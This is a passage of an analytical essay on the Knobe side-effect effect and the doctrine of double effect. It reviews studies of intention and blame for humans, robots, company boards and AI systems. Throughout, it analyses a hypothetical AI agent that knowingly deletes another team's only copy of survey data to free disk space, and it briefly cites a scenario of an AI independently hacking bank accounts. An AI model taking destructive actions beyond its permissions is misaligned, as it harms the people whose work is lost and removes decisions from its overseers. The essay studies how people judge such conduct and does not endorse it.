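All of these figures come from a single story, however. *Evidence for the Context Dependence of the Side-Effect Effect* (Lau and Reisenzein, 2016) tested eleven stories on 565 German speakers, and a majority called the harm intentional in only two: the chairman story and a close copy in which the head of a drug company raises a price and some patients can no longer afford the medicine. When a minister improved the universities in a way that left many applicants without places, only 30% said he intentionally caused that harm. Similarly, 33% said a wartime sniper intentionally gave away his position when he fired.

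Lau and Reisenzein count a story as showing the effect only if a majority of people call the harmful side effect intentional. Their story about terrorists fell just short, at 49%, but only about one person in ten called the helpful side effect intentional. By the definition used here, that gap is a clear Knobe effect. They did not test a helpful version of most of the other stories, so it is hard to say how much of the effect disappeared. Even so, the variation between stories is a reason not to assume that the 82% or the 90.5% would hold for a deleted folder. Lau and Reisenzein suspect that people rely on stereotypes about the actor's social role, including the power and moral obligations that go with it.

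### Explanation 1: the badness of the harm

The chairman knows the same amount in both stories and cares equally little about the side effect, yet people give different answers about whether he caused it intentionally. The stories differ only in whether the effect is good or bad, so Knobe originally argued that people's moral evaluation of the effect must influence whether they call it intentional. If so, "intentionally" is partly a moral word, and people at least sometimes reverse the usual order of judgement by deciding how bad an act was before deciding what the actor meant to do.

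The main evidence is the experiment itself and its many replications. But if badness makes people call an effect intentional, we might expect a worse effect to seem more intentional. Oda (2023) tested this in Japan with the lieutenant story, using answers from 258 people. In the harm versions, the sergeant warned that soldiers would surely be killed, and then none, five or all ten of them died. The median intentionality rating, on a scale from 0 to 8, was 7 when nobody died and 8 when five or ten died, but these differences were not significant. In the help version, the median was 5.

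People called the action highly intentional even when the deaths the lieutenant expected never happened. The number of deaths affected blame a little more than it affected intentionality. The median blame rating was 6 when nobody died and 7 when five or ten people did. If this carries over to the informed deletion, finding a forgotten backup afterwards would make people blame the agent less but would hardly change how intentional they think the deletion was.

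Oda's result doesn't refute Knobe's explanation. In each harm version, at least about half of the participants chose the highest possible rating, which left little room for a difference to appear. People may also treat intentionality as yes-or-no, so that any serious harm is enough for them to call a side effect intentional. The evidence on severity is mixed. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde (2017) found that legal experts rated very bad side effects as more intentional than somewhat bad ones. *Not as Bad as Painted?* suggests that their finding may be a special case of the Knobe effect.

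The minister story is a bigger problem for the view that people call a side effect intentional just because it is bad. Participants rated the loss of university places 7 out of 10 for badness on average, yet fewer than a third said that the minister caused it intentionally.

### Explanation 2: falling short of the expected attitude

Pettit and Knobe later proposed a broader explanation, which has four steps:

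1. People place an actor's attitude to a result on a scale that runs from strongly against it to strongly for it.
2. They compare this attitude with the one they think the actor should have. A decent chairman would be at least somewhat against harming the environment and somewhat in favour of helping it.
3. Indifference is therefore more favourable to the harm than it should be, and less favourable to the help.
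4. People call a result intentional when the actor's attitude to it seems favourable enough by comparison with what they expected.

Other judgements also depend on a standard. For example, ten minutes is a long wait for a lift but a short wait for a doctor.

If this is right, the effect should also appear with other words for a positive attitude, and Pettit and Knobe found that it does. On a scale from 1 to 7, people agreed more that the chairman "decided" to harm the environment (4.6) than that he "decided" to help it (2.7). In another story, an assistant manager argued for a procedure that would raise profits and give the staff either more or less work. People agreed more that she was "in favour of" making the staff do more work (3.8) than less (2.6), and the results for "advocated" were nearly the same. An earlier study they cite found the same pattern for "desire".

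People should then be less likely to call the harm intentional when the actor regrets it, because regret is closer to the attitude he should have. Lau and Reisenzein compared a profit-seeking chairman who found the harm terrible with one who didn't care. But 82% of participants called the harm intentional when he regretted it, compared with 65% when he was indifferent. Each group had only about 20 people, so the apparent reversal means little, but regret seems unlikely to have a large effect in the expected direction.

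In a study by Phelan and Sarkissian (2008), only 29% of people called a side effect intentional when a city planner said he felt terrible about increasing joblessness. Something about the story other than his regret probably kept that figure low, because Lau and Reisenzein replaced the regret with "I don't care" and got an even lower figure, 18%.

A more general weakness of the explanation is also that researchers rarely measure what attitude people expect. They can therefore explain almost any result afterwards by supposing, for example, that people expected a different attitude from a minister than from a chairman.

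### Explanation 3: a cost knowingly paid

Machery (2008) explained the effect without appealing to morality. In his account, people see the harm as a drawback that the chairman accepts in order to get the profit. They think that anyone who knowingly accepts a drawback for a benefit brings it about intentionally. A helpful side effect is not a drawback, so this reasoning does not apply to the help story.

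The best evidence that people can call a side effect intentional without judging it morally comes from a story in which nobody does anything wrong. A thirsty customer hears that the largest smoothie now costs a dollar more, says that he doesn't care, and buys it. In one study, 95% of participants said that he intentionally paid the extra dollar. This result is less secure than it looks, though, because only 44% of Lau and Reisenzein's participants gave the same answer when they read a German version about lemonade. Those participants also read a version in which the same outcome was a goal or a means rather than a side effect, and the contrast may have made them stricter about what they called intentional.

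The main objection to Machery's explanation comes from Pettit and Knobe's experiments with other words. People may naturally say that someone incurred a cost intentionally, but they do not normally say that someone is *in favour of* the costs they incur. Yet "in favour of" shows the same asymmetry as "intentionally". Machery's explanation might still partly explain the asymmetry for "intentionally", while some other process explains it for the other words.

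### Explanation 4: different mental states in the two stories

The explanations so far mostly assume that the chairman has the same state of mind in both stories, but other researchers doubt this. Guglielmo and Malle (2010) pointed out that "I don't care at all" may not express neutrality. Someone who says it about harm seems at least slightly willing for the harm to happen, whereas someone who says it about a benefit seems not to be trying to achieve it. If readers draw these conclusions, they are judging two different states of mind, so their different answers are reasonable.

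A related explanation, as Proft, Dieball and Rakoczy (2019) describe it, is that an actor who knowingly breaks a norm breaks it intentionally, because doing so involves an intention to disregard it. To follow a norm intentionally, she must let it guide her, as well as knowingly doing what it requires. The chairman disregards a norm against harming the environment when he harms it, but he is not guided by a norm in favour of helping when he helps it. Hindriks takes a similar view, in which the difference between the two cases depends on how the actor responds to the reasons for and against acting.

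*Assessing the Knobe Effect in Autistic and Non Autistic* describes a third possibility, that people think the chairman's action is more likely to cause the harm than the benefit, even though the vice-president predicts both with equal confidence.

People consider what an actor wants when they judge whether a harm was intentional. When Lau and Reisenzein rewrote nine stories so that the actor wanted the harm or used it to reach his goal, the share of "intentional" answers rose from 32% to 81%. Changing the actor's stated attitude or the moral quality of his main goal had no comparable effect. The simple view predicts the rise.

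Regret's weak influence counts against Guglielmo and Malle's version. Participants noticed the regret, rating how bad the chairman thought the harm was at 3.95 on an 11-point scale when he regretted it and 1.40 when he didn't care, but this had little effect on whether they thought he acted intentionally. The norm version explains this better, because a chairman who feels terrible and goes ahead has still knowingly broken the norm. It also fits Oda's finding that the lieutenant's action seemed intentional even when nobody died. But it has trouble explaining the smoothie case, since paying an extra dollar breaks no norm. Knobe has also objected that Hindriks's view doesn't explain why moral judgement affects so many concepts.

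### Explanation 5: the wording of the question

Perhaps people say the chairman harmed the environment intentionally in order to condemn him, even though they don't really believe it. They can only answer yes or no, and answering no might seem to excuse his bad behavior. In the help story there is nobody to condemn, so they say what they believe, which is that he didn't help intentionally.

Lindauer and Southwood (2021) tested whether people call a chairman's harm to the environment intentional in order to condemn him, by giving them another way to condemn him. They asked people how much they agreed that he did not harm the environment intentionally, but did so knowingly, was morally responsible and deserved blame. People tended to agree, about as much as readers of a story in which he helped the environment agreed that he did not help it intentionally.

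Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler, in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, suspected that people were agreeing with the blame and overlooking the denial. In each of their three studies, people could express their disapproval either way:

- Sixty-seven people ranked four statements that combined intentionality and responsibility in every possible way. The statement that the chairman was responsible and acted intentionally came first for 52%. The statement that he was responsible but did not act intentionally came first for 21%.
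- Another 250 people rated either one of the statements or all four. If people had called the harm intentional only because they had no other way to condemn it, seeing all four should have changed their ratings. It made no detectable difference.
- The last 54 people first rated whether the chairman was responsible and deserved blame, and only then whether he acted intentionally. They still tended to agree that he did. Nobody agreed that he was responsible and then denied that he acted intentionally.

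This is strong evidence that a wish to condemn does not produce the whole effect. But in the second study, half of the people who saw all four statements agreed both that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and that he did not. Sytsma and colleagues suggest that "intentionally" may have a narrow sense, which covers only what people want or choose as a means, and a wide sense, which also covers what they do knowingly and deserve blame for. Two reviewers who disagree about whether an agent did something intentionally may therefore be using the word in different senses, even if they agree about everything the agent did.

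Schmidt-Petri and colleagues conclude from the differences between groups that there is almost certainly no single true explanation. They may be right, but their data alone don't show it, because one process could give different results in people who start with different norms. I think the regret results and Oda's study fit the norm explanation best, and that the wording explanation has the least support.

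### When the actor is a machine that states no attitude

The chairman says he doesn't care about the harm, but an AI agent's trace may contain no such statement. In the informed deletion case, the trace might show only that the agent read the survey team's note and then deleted the folder.

People still tend to call harm intentional when a human actor expresses no attitude. When Lau and Reisenzein's chairman expressed none, 62% of people said that he harmed the environment intentionally if his goal was profit, and 90% if it was to make cheaper and more durable products. Again, there were only about 20 people in each group. For a minister who expressed no attitude, between 20% and 30% said the harm was intentional. Lau and Reisenzein suspect that people rely on stereotypes when an actor's attitude isn't stated. If so, judgments of AI agents will depend heavily on what people assume about them,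 and those assumptions may vary more than assumptions about chairmen.

Comparing the informed deletion with a helpful one shows what each explanation predicts. Suppose the note had said that the folder contained a virus about to destroy the survey team's data. The agent reads the note, deletes the folder to free space, and saves the data as a side effect. If there is a Knobe effect, more people will call the loss in the first case intentional than the rescue in the second.

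| Explanation | The effect should appear if people... | It should be weak or absent if people... |
|---|---|---|
| Badness of the harm | think the loss is bad, whatever they believe about the agent's attitude | refuse to call anything software does intentional |
| Expected attitude | expect the agent to protect other people's data and read the deletion as indifference | think software has no attitudes to compare with a standard |
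| Cost knowingly paid | believe the agent weighed the loss against the release | believe it never treated the loss as a cost |
| Different mental states | infer that the agent was willing to cause the loss, or knew of a norm and disregarded it | think it only processed the words of the note |
| Wording of the question | want to condemn the agent | blame only the engineer or the developer |

Experiments with robots and companies, including *You Did That on Purpose!*, are relevant to some of these predictions. Changing the agent's trace could help separate the others. If the agent wrote "the survey data will be lost, but the release is more important", Machery's explanation predicts that more people would call the loss intentional than if the trace didn't mention it, while the badness explanation predicts no change. Asking people to rate the engineer's blame before they judge the agent would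 test the wording explanation.

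## What people think a machine intended, knew and wanted

Whether the Knobe effect applies to machines depends partly on which mental states people attribute to them. Researchers have studied this with robots, companies and AI systems, mostly by taking a story about a person and replacing the person with one of these.

### An android, a humanoid robot and a missing effect

Kegel and Ghanem's *You Did That on Purpose!* (2024) compares three actors whose decisions have a good or bad side effect: a human, an android (a robot built to look like a person) and a humanoid robot (roughly human in shape but plainly a machine). The Knobe effect appeared for the human and the android, but not for the humanoid robot. The paper concludes that the effect becomes more relevant as robots become more human-like. If so, it should be weak for an AI agent that has no body and that the reviewer knows only through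 its trace.

To show that a robot's appearance changes the Knobe effect, a study has to compare the size of the effect between robots directly. Finding a significant effect for one robot and not for another is not enough. Suppose 50 people read each story, and 60% call the android's harm intentional while 36% say the same of its help. That gap of 24 points has a p-value of about .02. If the figures for the humanoid robot are 50% and 36%, the gap is 14 points, with a p-value of about .16. A researcher would report a Knobe effect for the android and none for the humanoid. But the two gaps differ by only 10 points, and a test of that difference gives a p-value of about .47. The 95% interval for the humanoid's gap runs from about −5 to 33 points, so its true gap could even be larger than the android's.

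Opposite beliefs can also lead people to give similar answers to the harm and help stories. People might refuse to call anything a robot does intentional, or they might think a robot does everything on purpose because it follows a program. But the two beliefs would lead to very different reviews of the informed deletion.

Kegel and Ghanem also ran a *mediation analysis*, which tests whether one thing affects another by way of a third. For example, a harmful side effect might make people blame the actor more, and the extra blame might make them call the effect intentional. None of the existing explanations they tested accounted for the android's Knobe effect in this way. This is weak evidence against those explanations, because a mediation analysis can miss a real effect if the questionnaire measures the middle step badly. However, the result leaves open the possibility that people reach the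 same answer about androids and humans for different reasons.

### How the story describes the robot

*The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) reports seven vignette experiments that compare a robot with a human. When the stories described what the actor thinks, knows or wants (*mentalistic* descriptions), participants judged the human's action more intentional, and the human more morally responsible, when the consequences were bad. They also held the robot more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones, but rated its action as equally intentional in both cases.

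This is a second result showing no Knobe effect for a robot, which makes the humanoid result above more believable. People hold the chairman more responsible for harm than for benefit, and they are also more likely to call the harm intentional. For the robot, only the responsibility judgements differed. This suggests that holding an actor more responsible for harm isn't enough to make people call the harm intentional.

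The researchers then removed the descriptions of mental states and clarified the question about moral responsibility. The pattern reversed, with participants rating good consequences as more intentional than bad ones, for both the human and the robot, and giving more praise for them. The researchers suggest that people default to a charitable explanation when nothing in the story points to a guilty state of mind.

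That is surprising, because most people in Lau and Reisenzein's study still said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally when he expressed no attitude. The results may differ because that chairman still knew about the harm. If the 2025 stories left out knowledge as well as attitude, readers may have taken the harm for an accident, and a reversed effect would then be weak evidence about side effects that the actor foresaw. The change to the responsibility question may also have influenced the other answers.

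O'Reilly (2025) concludes in *Robots as Moral Agents* that how a story frames a robot's behaviour could influence how responsible people think the robot is and what they think it intended. *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces* found that emotional information can make a robot seem more intentional, both in people's ratings and in the brain's automatic processing of its face.

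What an action trace includes also frames the agent's behaviour. A log that lists only commands is like a story that doesn't describe mental states. A trace that includes the agent's reasoning, such as "I know the survey team has no other copy", is much closer to the original chairman story. Two reviewers could therefore disagree about whether the agent destroyed the data intentionally because one saw the reasoning and the other saw only the commands.

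Evaluators can introduce the same problem when they write their reports. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises research on AI "scheming", in which a model appears to pursue hidden goals, for using words that imply beliefs, preferences and goals when the findings often don't support them. In one experiment it discusses, researchers told a model to write positive comments on a post about a company's electric-vehicle research, but did not tell it how the comments would be used. The instruction is enough to explain the comments without assuming that the model had a goal of its own. If an evaluator's report says that an agent "decided to sacrifice" the survey data, a manager who reads only the report may take the intention as fact.

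People readily credit a program with understanding, empathy or intentions because of superficial features of its language, a tendency called the *ELIZA effect* after an early chatbot. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such descriptions support at most an "as-if" kind of agency, and that claims of real intention in a machine need independent evidence. This argument is about what machines are and doesn't predict how a reviewer will describe one.

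### Boards as another non-human actor

People readily say that a company wants, decides and lies, even though it has no brain or feelings. In *The Group Knobe Effect*, Michael and Szigeti (2018) replaced the chairman in Knobe's story with the company's board. In the harm story, the board says, "We don't care at all about harming the environment", and 96.8% of participants agreed that it harmed the environment intentionally. In the help story, 20.6% agreed that it helped intentionally. The average ratings were 7.48 and 1.29 on a scale from 0 to 8, so the effect was at least as clear as Knobe's own.

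Another 75 people rated blame or praise. Michael and Szigeti used separate participants because they worried that answering one question would influence the answer to the other. Blame averaged 7.23 and praise 3.45. Everyone who read the harm story thought the board deserved blame.

These participants might just have been thinking of the individual members, each of whom didn't care about the environment. To test this, Michael and Szigeti removed the board's quoted reply and added that every member personally opposed the programme and tried to prevent it, but that the interests of the company and its shareholders prevailed and the board went ahead. The experiment had 102 participants. In the harm group, 75.9% still called the harm intentional, while 22.9% of the help group called the help intentional.

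People can call a side effect intentional even when no individual in the story was willing to cause it. This makes it less likely that the pattern requires an actor with a mind like a person's. Because the pattern appears when people judge companies, its absence for the humanoid robot is harder to explain.

The comparison is weak in one respect, because a board consists of people. Readers may doubt that all the members really tried to stop a programme they then approved, and those who suspected them of giving in could still have condemned them. An AI agent has no human members to condemn, although people such as the engineer and the developer are involved with it.

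### The groundwater experiment

Stuart and Kneer used their story about Jarvis and the polluting fertiliser to compare a human, a company and a robot directly. They recruited 614 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They excluded those who failed an attention check or answered in under 15 seconds, which left 513 people, or about 43 for each of the 12 versions.

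Each version states whether Jarvis knows about the pollution. In the harm versions, a dry season leaves the fertiliser undiluted and many people suffer serious health consequences. In the no-harm versions, heavy rain dilutes it and nobody falls ill. The weather determines the outcome, so Jarvis takes the same risk in both.

The table gives the partial eta squared for each factor. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

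| What participants rated | Human, company or robot | Knowledge or ignorance | Harm or no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong the action was | .001 | .189* | .018* |
| How much blame Jarvis deserved | .038* | .219* | .002 |
| Whether Jarvis knew he would pollute | .009 | .574* | .002 |
| Whether Jarvis wanted to pollute | .006 | .132* | .000 |

Knowledge mattered far more than anything else. Average wrongness ratings were above the midpoint of the scale for all three actors when Jarvis knew about the pollution, and below it for all three when Jarvis didn't. The type of actor made no detectable difference to wrongness and only a small difference to blame. By analogy, a reviewer would judge the informed deletion much more harshly than the unchecked one, roughly as they would if an employee had typed the command.

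The analogy is closer for the informed version than for the unchecked one. The story about Stuart and Kneer's ignorant Jarvis doesn't mention any easy way for Jarvis to find out. The agent in the unchecked version could easily have checked, so people might blame it more than they blamed Jarvis.

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports a similar split between judgements of wrongness and judgements of the actor. People in the United States, Japan and Germany judged an action by either a human or a robot pilot. They rated the action as about equally wrong, but held the robot less responsible. The difference in responsibility was large in Germany (*d* = 1.22) and Japan (0.80) and smaller in the United States (0.62). Even so, the robot's average responsibility rating was above the midpoint overall.

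Participants were less willing to say that Jarvis *wanted* to pollute. Knowledge raised these ratings, but they stayed below the midpoint for every actor in every version. People therefore seem to distinguish a robot that foresees harm from one that aims at it, as they do with humans.

The experiment does not show whether people thought Jarvis polluted the groundwater *intentionally*. Stuart and Kneer's preprint lists a question about this but reports no ratings for it, and the published version omits the question. Even with those ratings, the experiment would not have tested the Knobe effect, because no version of the story has a helpful side effect.

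Among the 181 participants who read about the robot, general attitudes towards robots (how fascinating, worrying, likeable and overrated they found them) had almost no correlation with blame (−.05). Those who agreed more strongly that the robot knew about the pollution tended to blame it more (.57). Some of that correlation comes from the study's design, because some participants read that the robot knew and others read that it didn't.

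### Whether "knew" means knew

Someone who says that a car "wants" to change lanes because its indicator is flashing doesn't mean that the car has desires. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term *intentional stance* for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, because that is easier than working through its design. People might likewise say that a robot "knew" about the pollution without meaning it literally.

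Stuart and Kneer distinguish two versions of their "slippery slope" hypothesis. In the moderate version, the intentional stance leads people to treat the robot as a moral agent automatically, but if they stopped to think, they would withdraw the claim that it really knows anything. In the strong version, they come to believe that the robot knows, and would still believe it on reflection.

To find out which is right, Stuart and Kneer showed participants the story again, followed by four statements on a single screen:

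- Jarvis knew he'd pollute the groundwater.
- Jarvis "knew" he'd pollute the groundwater.
- Jarvis had information that he'd pollute the groundwater.
- Jarvis was aware that he'd pollute the groundwater.

Participants rated their agreement with each statement. If they had been speaking loosely about the robot, they should have agreed less with the first statement than with the second or third, and this gap should have been larger for the robot than for the human. The wording had a small effect overall (partial eta squared .015), but there was no sign that this effect differed between the robot and the human (p = .39). Stuart and Kneer take this as support for the strong version.

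The test is clever, but I don't think it settles the matter. The statements overlap, since someone who knows a thing also has information about it. A participant could agree with all four and mean very little by "knew". Asking people to choose the single best description would have been more revealing.

The correlations in the paper also raise doubts about whether participants noticed the quotation marks. Participants rated "Jarvis knew" on one screen, then rated it again on the next, along with a version with *"knew"* in quotation marks. Among those who read about the robot, adding the quotation marks changed the answers less than repeating the question did. Their two ratings of the unquoted statement correlated at .91, while their ratings of *knew* and *"knew"* on the second screen correlated at .97.

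A more basic problem is that participants had already read "Jarvis knows this" in the story, so their agreement that Jarvis knew may show only that they had read it. The ratings of what Jarvis wanted are better evidence, because participants had to infer this, but those ratings were low for everyone.

The story also made the robot sound like a person. In the appendix materials, it has a man's name, "can take his own decisions", and is called "he" in the questions. Mentalistic wording mattered a lot in the 2025 robot experiments, so people might attribute less knowledge to a nameless program. Stuart and Kneer suggest that participants may have imagined a futuristic, human-like machine, and propose a follow-up that compares such a machine with a plain "AI-in-a-box".

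Other studies they cite show that people don't credit machines with every mental state. When Banks asked people directly whether a particular robot had a mind, about 60% said no. De Graaf and Malle found that people explain robots' behaviour by their beliefs and desires, but mention wants and needs less often than when they explain humans' behaviour. Mikalonytė and Kneer found that people accept an AI system's pictures as art but are unwilling to say that it had artistic intentions. But Kneer found that people were as willing to say a robot intended to deceive someone as they were to say a human did.

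A reviewer may say that an agent knew about the survey data, deny that it has a mind, and see no conflict. Whether "knew" is meant literally may not matter much for predicting blame. It would matter if the reviewer had to defend the claim, for example to a developer who replies that the model only processed the words of the note.

### Less blame when the harm happens

People usually blame a human more when a risky action turns out badly than when it turns out well. Stuart and Kneer found this pattern for the human and the company when Jarvis did not know about the pollution. But participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, which Stuart and Kneer call the *inverse outcome effect*.

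The outcome clearly affected blame differently for different actors (p < .001, partial eta squared .040). When harm occurred, participants blamed the robot less than the human or the company, whether or not it knew about the pollution (all p-values below .007). The evidence that the robot's own blame dropped is weaker, since the drop was only just significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = .047) and not significant when it didn't (p = .078).

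With about 45 people in each robot version, p-values like these correspond to a Cohen's *d* of about 0.4, which would be a noticeable effect if it were real. The two comparisons used different participants and showed a difference in the same direction, and their combined p-value is about .008. However, Stuart and Kneer had not predicted the effect and found it while comparing many pairs of averages, so it needs a new experiment designed to test it. The effect size of .040 is also not much larger than the .025 that they discount for wrongness.

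Ratings of knowledge followed a similar pattern. Participants rated the robot as knowing less than the human when harm occurred (p = .027) but not when it didn't (p = .91). Stuart and Kneer suggest that people may blame the robot less because they attribute less of a guilty mind to it, although the corresponding differences in ratings of desire were not significant.

Their preprint offers three explanations for the drop in blame:

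1. **Finding someone responsible.** When people have fallen ill, participants want to make sure that a human answers for it. They play down the robot's guilt so that the search continues. When nobody is hurt, they have no need to search, and can blame the robot freely.
2. **Teaching a lesson.** Blame is a way to change behaviour. After a near miss, people blame the robot so that it will be more careful. After real harm, they direct the lesson at the human they see as the real cause.
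3. **Making an example.** Publicly unplugging a guilty robot would not deter other robots, so people look for a human whose punishment would deter other humans.

Stuart and Kneer prefer the first explanation, the only one they kept in the published version. They point out that the third doesn't explain why people blame the robot so much when no harm occurs. The second is also incomplete, since a robot that needs to learn caution after a near miss would seem to need it at least as much after an accident.

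The first explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. Participants rated only Jarvis and weren't asked how much blame the farming company deserved for its robot's actions, so there is no evidence that they shifted blame to anyone else. One test would be to add a manager who publicly accepts responsibility for the pollution. If people play down the robot's guilt so they can keep looking for a human to blame, they should then have less reason to do so.

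A study of traffic accidents by Hong, cited by Stuart and Kneer, provides contrary evidence. People blamed AI drivers more than human drivers for the same accidents, and the difference grew as the harm became more serious. Hong compared degrees of harm, while the groundwater story compares harm with a lucky escape, so both results could be right. But anyone who expects people to go easier on a machine after a serious harm has to explain why they didn't do so for AI drivers.

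The effect would have practical consequences if it held up. Stuart and Kneer warn that a system that learns from people's criticism could learn to prefer riskier actions, because people would blame it less when it caused harm. One possible benefit they see is that people would be less likely to excuse the humans responsible. In the disk-space case, the engineer might criticise the agent more sharply after finding a spare copy of the survey data than after learning that the data was permanently lost.

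### Judgements of chatbots and AI systems

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) includes a scenario closer to software that runs commands on a server than the farming story with robots is. In some versions, a human tells an AI to make money, and the AI independently decides to do it by hacking bank accounts. In others, the roles are swapped. Participants gave higher ratings for causality, blame and foreseeability to whichever party did the hacking.

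This suggests that people judge an AI's foresight partly by the role it plays. But the comparison was between the two parties in the same story, so it doesn't show that people credit a hacking AI with as much foresight as a hacking human. The owner's loss is also easy to foresee when someone decides to hack a bank account, whereas an agent that deletes a large folder might have no idea what was inside.

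What an AI has done can also change what people think it is capable of. In *The AI Double Standard* (2024), participants read about a human or a chatbot that did something either immoral or morally neutral. The immoral act increased the actor's perceived *negative moral agency*, roughly its capacity to do wrong, more for the chatbot than for the human. One possible reason is that people already assume a human can do wrong, so an immoral act changes their view less. A reviewer who discovers that an agent has made a harmful deletion may therefore be more likely to see bad intent in its other actions, including those that had looked innocent.

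Neither experiment tested whether people think a language-model agent caused a side effect intentionally, and no published experiment appears to have tested this with people who had read an agent's trace. The existing vignettes are a poor substitute in one respect, because Stuart and Kneer's participants were told that the robot knew. A reviewer of the informed deletion sees only that the agent opened the survey team's note and ran the command eleven seconds later, and has to decide whether that counts as knowing.

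## Harm as a means and harm as a by-product

If the reviewer concludes that the agent knew about the survey data, the reviewer still has to decide whether the release could justify the loss. According to the principle of double effect, that depends partly on whether the loss was a means to the release or a side effect of it. Psychologists have used the principle's best-known examples to test whether people hold machines to the same standards as humans, but most of their experiments test a different distinction.

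### The four conditions

Thomas Aquinas usually gets the credit for the principle. He argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence if she intends only to save her own life and uses no more force than she needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* sets out two traditional versions, one from the New Catholic Encyclopedia and one by Joseph Mangan (1949). In both, a person may do something that has a good effect and a bad one if it meets four conditions:

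| Condition | What a reviewer has to establish | The informed deletion |
|---|---|---|
| The act is good or neutral in itself | What kind of act it was, apart from these two effects | Deleting a folder to free space is neutral, but deleting another team's folder without permission may not be |
| The actor does not intend the harm | What the actor was aiming at | Nothing in the trace suggests that the agent was aiming at the loss |
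| The harm does not produce the good | How the good result came about | The space came from removing the files, not from the team being without its data |
| The good is important enough to justify the harm | How much each result matters | A release that could wait a day probably doesn't justify losing data that nobody can replace |

The trace may help show what the agent was aiming at and how the space became free. It is much less useful for judging the last condition, because only the survey team can say what the data were worth.

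The New Catholic Encyclopedia adds that an actor who can get the good effect without the bad one should do so. Michael Walzer goes further, arguing that people who foresee harming others must accept some extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce the harm. The informed agent could have copied the folder elsewhere or asked the survey team first, so a reviewer who applied the whole principle would probably condemn the deletion, even after agreeing that the loss was a side effect.

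The doctrine of double effect does not excuse a harm just because it is a side effect, though people sometimes treat that as a complete excuse. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a doctor may give a dying patient morphine for pain while foreseeing that it will hasten death, but may not give a lethal dose to relieve the pain of kidney stones.

The principle also does not rule out every harm that serves as a means. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a life harms the patient as a means and does nothing wrong. Traditional Catholic versions absolutely forbid killing an innocent person as a means. Other versions only require a stronger justification for a harm used as a means than for the same harm as a side effect. These weaker versions fit cases of lost data better, because hardly anyone thinks destroying data is always forbidden.

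### The switch and the footbridge

A runaway trolley is heading for five people who can't escape. In the *switch* dilemma, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the *footbridge* dilemma, the bystander can stop it only by pushing someone off a bridge into its path. Both actions kill one person and save five, but many people think diverting the trolley is permissible and pushing the person is wrong.

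The doctrine of double effect offers an explanation by distinguishing harm used as a means from harm that is a side effect. Diverting the trolley would save the five even if the side track were empty, so the death there is a side effect. Pushing someone into the trolley's path saves the five only if that person's body blocks it, so the harm is a means of saving them.

However, the bystander in the footbridge dilemma also has to touch the victim. *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to sacrifice someone when they felt physically closer to that person. People might therefore reject the push because it involves physical contact rather than because it uses the victim as a means.

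Hristova and Grinberg (2016), in *Should Moral Decisions be Different for Human and Artificial Cognitive Agents?*, avoided physical contact by having the actor press a button in both versions of their story. In the means version, the button releases the safety belt of a worker hanging above the rails, and his weight stops a runaway trolley. In the side-effect version, it drops a heavy container that stops the trolley, and a worker on top of the container falls with it. The study had 328 participants. Among those who read the side-effect version, 83% said the actor should press the button, compared with 62% of those who read the means version. So the distinction seems to matter even without physical contact.

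The distinction between acting and allowing is also separate from the distinction between means and side effect. It can't explain why people judge the two trolley dilemmas differently, because the bystander acts in both. Harm can also be allowed either as a means or as a side effect. If the agent sees that another program is about to erase the survey folder and does nothing because it needs the space, it allows the loss as a side effect. If it does nothing because company policy will release the reserved space only once no copy of the data exists, it allows the loss as a means.

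### How finely to describe a means

The survey team's loss counts as a side effect because the plan would have succeeded without it. By the same test, the victim's death in the footbridge case is also a side effect, because the trolley stops when it hits the body and would stop even if the victim somehow survived. Double effect then no longer explains its most famous example. This is the *problem of closeness*, in which some harms are so close to the means that it seems artificial to say the actor intended the means but not the harm.

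The disk-space case has the same problem. Here are four descriptions of what the informed agent did:

- It marked part of the disk as free.
- It deleted a folder.
- It destroyed the only copy of the survey data.
- It cost the survey team its work.

A defender of the agent can say that only the first two were part of its plan. A critic can reply that deleting the folder *was* destroying the data, since no other copy existed, and that the agent had read the note. They disagree about how to describe what the agent did, even though they accept everything in the trace.

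FitzPatrick (2006) points out in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"* that many people use the distinction between intending harm and merely foreseeing it to separate terrorist acts from certain acts of war. If a bomber can describe his means so narrowly that the description leaves out the deaths, the distinction excuses far too much.

One reply is to keep the strict test and accept its implications. The reviewer can check the answer by changing a single fact, such as whether a second copy exists, and can still condemn a side effect that was disproportionate or easy to avoid. The drawback is that something other than double effect has to explain what is wrong with the push.

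Another approach is to distinguish what a means *causes* from what it *amounts to*. Deleting the last copy of the data amounts to destroying the data, because nothing further has to happen, so the loss of the data is part of the agent's means. If the survey team then misses a deadline, that is a later consequence of the deletion and therefore a side effect. Most people would probably describe the deletion this way, but it can be hard to say where one event ends and its consequences begin.

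Warren Quinn replies by looking at how the actor involves the victim. In what he calls *direct agency*, the actor deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves the actor's purpose, and this contributes to their harm. Pushing the person off the footbridge is a clear example, whether or not the death itself is useful. Diverting the trolley toward the person on the side track doesn't count, because the bystander who diverts it has no use for anyone there. Quinn thinks direct agency can be permissible, but that it needs a greater benefit to justify it than other harmful acts do.

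It is unclear how Quinn's view applies to the survey team. The agent had no use for the team, and an abandoned folder would have served it just as well. But it removed something belonging to the team to achieve its goal, and Quinn's definition is about involving people, not their property. A stock example of double effect, the soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect others, raises a different difficulty. Shelly Kagan points out that if someone else shoved the soldier onto the grenade, we would say that this person intended the harm. The soldier who jumps involves himself in stopping the blast just as directly, so the act can't be permissible on the grounds that his death is a mere side effect.

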